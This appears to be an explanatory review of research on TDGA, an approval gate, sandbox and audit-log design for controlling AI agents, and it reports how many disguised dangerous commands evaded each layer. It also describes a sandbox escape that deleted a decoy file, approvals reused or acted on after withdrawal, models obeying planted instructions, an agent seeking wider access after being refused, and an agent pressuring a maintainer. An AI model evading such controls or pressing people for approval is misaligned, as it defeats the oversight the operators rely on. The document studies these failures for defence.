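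Products on the market have had trouble with approvals of this kind. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws that the makers of three agent products had already fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. These are only flaws that somebody found and reported, so they don't show how often approvals fail. Codex's override of a refusal allows a single retry, but Santos-Grueiro notes that the documentation does not state what a one-time approval is tied to.

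A hash also doesn't detect changes outside the program, which an approver might not realize. If the manufacturer's program looks up the account number in the supplier file when it runs, someone can redirect the payment by editing that file. Or the clerk may approve the payment at 9:00, learn at 9:10 that the invoice is fake and withdraw her approval. Both checks still pass because the program is unchanged and the approval is unused.

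When a service carries out an action, Santos-Grueiro would have it check that the approval still stands and that the facts behind it are still true. The check and the action must be one indivisible step, because otherwise the clerk could withdraw her approval between the two.

### From 115 successful evasions to nine

The 313 test cases fall into five groups: ordinary tasks, plainly dangerous actions, attempts to evade the rules, changes made after approval, and faults such as a missing file. Each case specifies the verdict a good policy should return. The researcher finalized the cases before testing any version of the system and did not change them afterwards.

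The evasion cases are dangerous actions written so that a gate might not recognise them. Five could not have run on the test computer, so the researcher left them out of the main results to avoid crediting the gate for stopping them. The main results include the other 117 evasion cases.

The researcher compared eight variants of the system, from no protection to the full set of layers. These five show the main steps:

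| Variant | Evasion cases that got through, out of 117 | What the step changes |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 (98.3%) | |
| Gate with rules about the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | Several mechanisms |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | Several mechanisms |
| The same, plus a check of the file's exact bytes before it runs | 36 (30.8%) | One mechanism |
| The same, plus the operating system's sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | One mechanism |

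Only the last two steps isolate a single mechanism. The step from the simple gate to all four roles also added a log, stricter handling of faults and the option of sending actions as forms. That step stopped 15 more evasion cases, but nobody can tell how many of them the separation of roles stopped.

One of the other variants accepted only forms, and 4 of 18 evasion cases got past it. This 22% isn't comparable with the percentages in the table, because most evasion cases are commands that cannot be sent as forms.

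The byte check made no difference to the evasion cases because those actions were dangerous from the start, so the approver and the executor received the same command. It did help in the 31 cases where something changed after approval. The four roles blocked 19 of these without the byte check and 28 with it. The simple gate blocked only 2 of the 27 that it could handle, and the sandbox stopped no more of them. A company that tested its controls only with disguised commands could therefore conclude that the byte check was useless and remove it.

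### The sandbox's share of the protection

The sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36 evasion cases, compared with 15 stopped by moving from a simple gate to four roles. The researcher acknowledges that crediting the four-role design with the whole result would overstate its contribution.

The sandbox has an advantage here because it doesn't need to interpret a command. No matter how an agent words a command to overwrite a system file, the operating system receives an attempt to write to that file and can block it.

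The 27 is a prediction the researcher calculated with a simplified model of the sandbox. To check the model, the researcher ran 94 of the evasion commands against the real sandbox on a copy of the system. Of these, 28 gave no usable result, for example because the agent itself refused or the command had no effect. Five of the remaining 66 (7.6%) did something, very close to the predicted 7.7%.

The close match is probably a coincidence. The model predicted that five of the 94 commands would take effect, and five did, but they were not the same five. Its prediction for the 66 usable commands was 3.0%. In the model, the sandbox blocks a program from deleting wherever it blocks it from writing, but the real sandbox didn't always do so.

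Only one of the five successes was clearly a real escape. It deleted a decoy file outside the agent's workspace, with no error message. Three others deleted files inside the workspace, and the remaining result was unclear because the agent had left scratch files there.

A second test provides better evidence for the sandbox. The researcher ran the same commands with the sandbox on and off and got 88 usable pairs. In 45 pairs, the command ran only with the sandbox off, and in none did it run only with the sandbox on. However, turning off the sandbox also turned off the automatic refusal of unanswered approval requests, so the sandbox may not have been what blocked all 45. In the first attempt at this test, two commands run with the sandbox off reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which the researcher noticed and restored.

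For an agent that runs commands, it seems sensible to set up a sandbox and a simple gate before building anything more complex. A sandbox gives the manufacturer's payments much less protection, because a fraudulent payment can go through a tool the agent is allowed to use. For payments, the executor's credentials and limits have to provide the hard boundary.

### Legitimate tasks that the system refused

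The full system at first appeared to refuse 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks, a false denial rate of 20.4%. Five of these refusals occurred because the model of the sandbox mistakenly treated reading a file as writing to it. Correcting this left six refusals, or 11.1%. With only 54 tasks, the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

The gate had allowed all six of these tasks. The refusals came from the sandbox, which let the agent write in fewer places than the gate's rules did. For example, the sandbox blocked changes in the computer's temporary folder, which the gate permitted.

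This mismatch annoys users, who get an approval followed by a failure, but giving both layers the same list of folders should fix it fairly easily. The danger is that someone will instead loosen the sandbox until users stop complaining. A company that changes the sandbox should rerun the evasion cases.

### Telling a model to ask first

Some companies tell the agent to get approval before doing anything dangerous and trust it to comply, instead of enforcing approval with a gate. The researcher tested this with Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received the same instruction and judged 150 of the cases five times.

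Going by each model's most common answer, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of the 59 evasion cases in the sample, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. TDGA permitted 9 of 117, but the comparison is only rough because the two sets of cases differ.

These numbers make the models look worse than they were, because "ask" counts as executed even when a model asked for approval as instructed. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked in about a third of its answers across all the cases. An attentive person would have stopped some of those dangerous actions. The test does expose a weakness, since nothing outside the model makes it wait for the answer.

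The models were also inconsistent. On a setting meant to minimise randomness, they gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. An auditor who tests a dangerous request once and sees the model refer it for approval therefore learns little about how the model will respond next time.

One advantage of the instruction was that it rarely blocked ordinary tasks. Two of the models blocked none of the 30, and the third blocked one.

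Other experiments have more directly compared telling an agent to follow a policy with enforcing it. *AIRGuard* (2026) reports that putting a security policy in the agent's prompt reduced the share of successful attacks from 22% to 17%. Enforcing the policy in software that checked each tool call reduced the share to 4%, but also interfered more with legitimate work.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested two small open models with planted instructions and found that the effect of a warning in the prompt depends heavily on the model. The warning hardly changed how often the smaller model followed the planted text (67% without it, 65% with it), but the larger model's rate fell from 86% to 55%. They also tested a rule-based monitor outside the models that allowed only what the user's task required. The models proposed the attacker's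 action in 64% and 84% of these attempts, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%.

Enforcement did not give the best result in every comparison. When Aljumaily and colleagues labeled untrusted text as such and added a detector for planted instructions, the larger model followed none of them, which was better than the monitor's 7.7%. But the attacks were fixed texts, and a real attacker could keep rewording them until the detector missed one.

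Better models follow such instructions more reliably if they have the relevant facts. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions partway through. Each model faced 36 such changes in each of three situations. For two of the models, the number of times they went ahead anyway was:

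| What the model could learn | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It received no signal | 25 | 30 |
| It received a notice | 1 | 0 |
| It had a tool for checking the status | 2 | 22 |

Some of the failures in the first row were unavoidable, because in most of those cases the model had no way to discover the change. The last row is more revealing, because GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12, although both had the same instruction and tool.

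An instruction telling the agent to get approval for dangerous actions takes little effort to add and probably prevents some harm, so it is worth including. But it is a poor basis for telling an auditor that somebody approves every dangerous action, because the agent that proposes an action also decides whether it needs approval.

### Four defects that the design review missed

The test cases uncovered four defects in TDGA's own code. The researcher had found none of them by reviewing the design.

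1. A programming mistake made two kinds of request fail every time. The system turned each failure into a refusal, so it looked stricter than intended when part of it was simply broken.
2. The log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once.
3. A file could change after approval and still run. In a test of seven such changes, two deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran.
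4. An approval could work more than once. The log looked normal, and the defect appeared only when the researcher submitted a used approval again.

TDGA's design tied each approval to exact bytes and made it valid only once. Because of the third and fourth defects, the software did not reliably enforce either property, and an auditor would not have learned this from the design alone.

The tests also needed checking, because one simulated fault silently stopped taking effect after a change to the code. The share of fault cases that the system handled safely appeared to fall from 87.5% to 81.2%, then returned to 87.5% once the researcher repaired the test. The system still failed to handle one fault case in eight safely, which is a lot for a control that should refuse whenever something breaks.

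### The log as a separate duty

The second defect matters because the other roles depend on the log. *Proof of Execution* (2026) argues that a system should separate recording from planning, authorising and executing, because otherwise the only evidence that the log is accurate is the log itself. If the manufacturer's agent writes its own log, a logged approval from the clerk is only the agent's claim that the clerk approved the payment.

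NIST has a similar rule for people. Its control AU-9(4), reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, restricts who may manage audit logging. NIST explains that privileged users who are themselves subject to an audit could turn off the logging or alter the records. An administrator who can both approve an agent's payments and delete log entries could remove the evidence of a bad approval.

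TDGA keeps its log where the agent cannot write to it, which protects against tampering. However, the log lost records when multiple processes wrote at the same time. It lost 9.7% of records with two processes, 21.9% with four, and 31.3% with eight. The log was complete in the main tests, which ran one action at a time.

A company that runs many agents at once could easily have this problem without knowing it, since a missing record raises no alarm. The executor checks the log to see whether someone has already used an approval, so losing that record might also let someone reuse it.

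The researcher fixed the defect by making the processes write one at a time. No records were lost after that, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that reads the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so the researcher recommends a separate check that counts them.

A growing log can also slow approvals. Finding a new approval in a log of 50,000 lines took 164 milliseconds at first, because the software read the whole file. After the researcher changed the software to start from the end of the file, the search took less than one millisecond. According to the preprint, a company that makes a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two.

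### Persuasion, collusion and other untested risks

None of the tests included a person whom the agent could try to persuade. In one run, the agent responded to a refusal by asking, unprompted, for wider access, and the system refused because no one was there to approve the request. If a tired developer had been at the keyboard, the agent might have explained why it needed the access, and the developer might have agreed. The researcher calls this a real and unmeasured risk. During AISI's exercise, an agent pressed an open-source maintainer to approve its code, which suggests that the risk is more than theoretical.

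Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a human approver who catches 90% of harmful requests at first and fewer as requests accumulate. When this approver was the only protection, an attacker who controlled the agent and kept asking got a severe action through every time. Even an approver who never tired failed in 92.6% of the simulated attacks. These results follow from the assumed catch rate, so they aren't evidence about real people. But they support the easy precaution of automatically refusing all further requests once an agent has made a fixed number in one task. Codex has a similar limit, but it counts only denied requests.

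The researcher did not test whether several agents could cooperate to defeat the separation of roles. TDGA's executor checks that an approval matches the program's bytes, but that check would still pass if one agent could obtain approvals for another's programs.

The rest of the evidence is also narrow. One person designed the system, wrote up the tests and judged the results, using a single Windows computer. The longest runs lasted about 24 hours, which is too short to show what happens when staff start adding exceptions to the rules. Commercial models change without notice, so the results for the three instructed models may soon be out of date. The preprint includes the test cases, raw results and code, so other researchers can repeat the tests on different systems.
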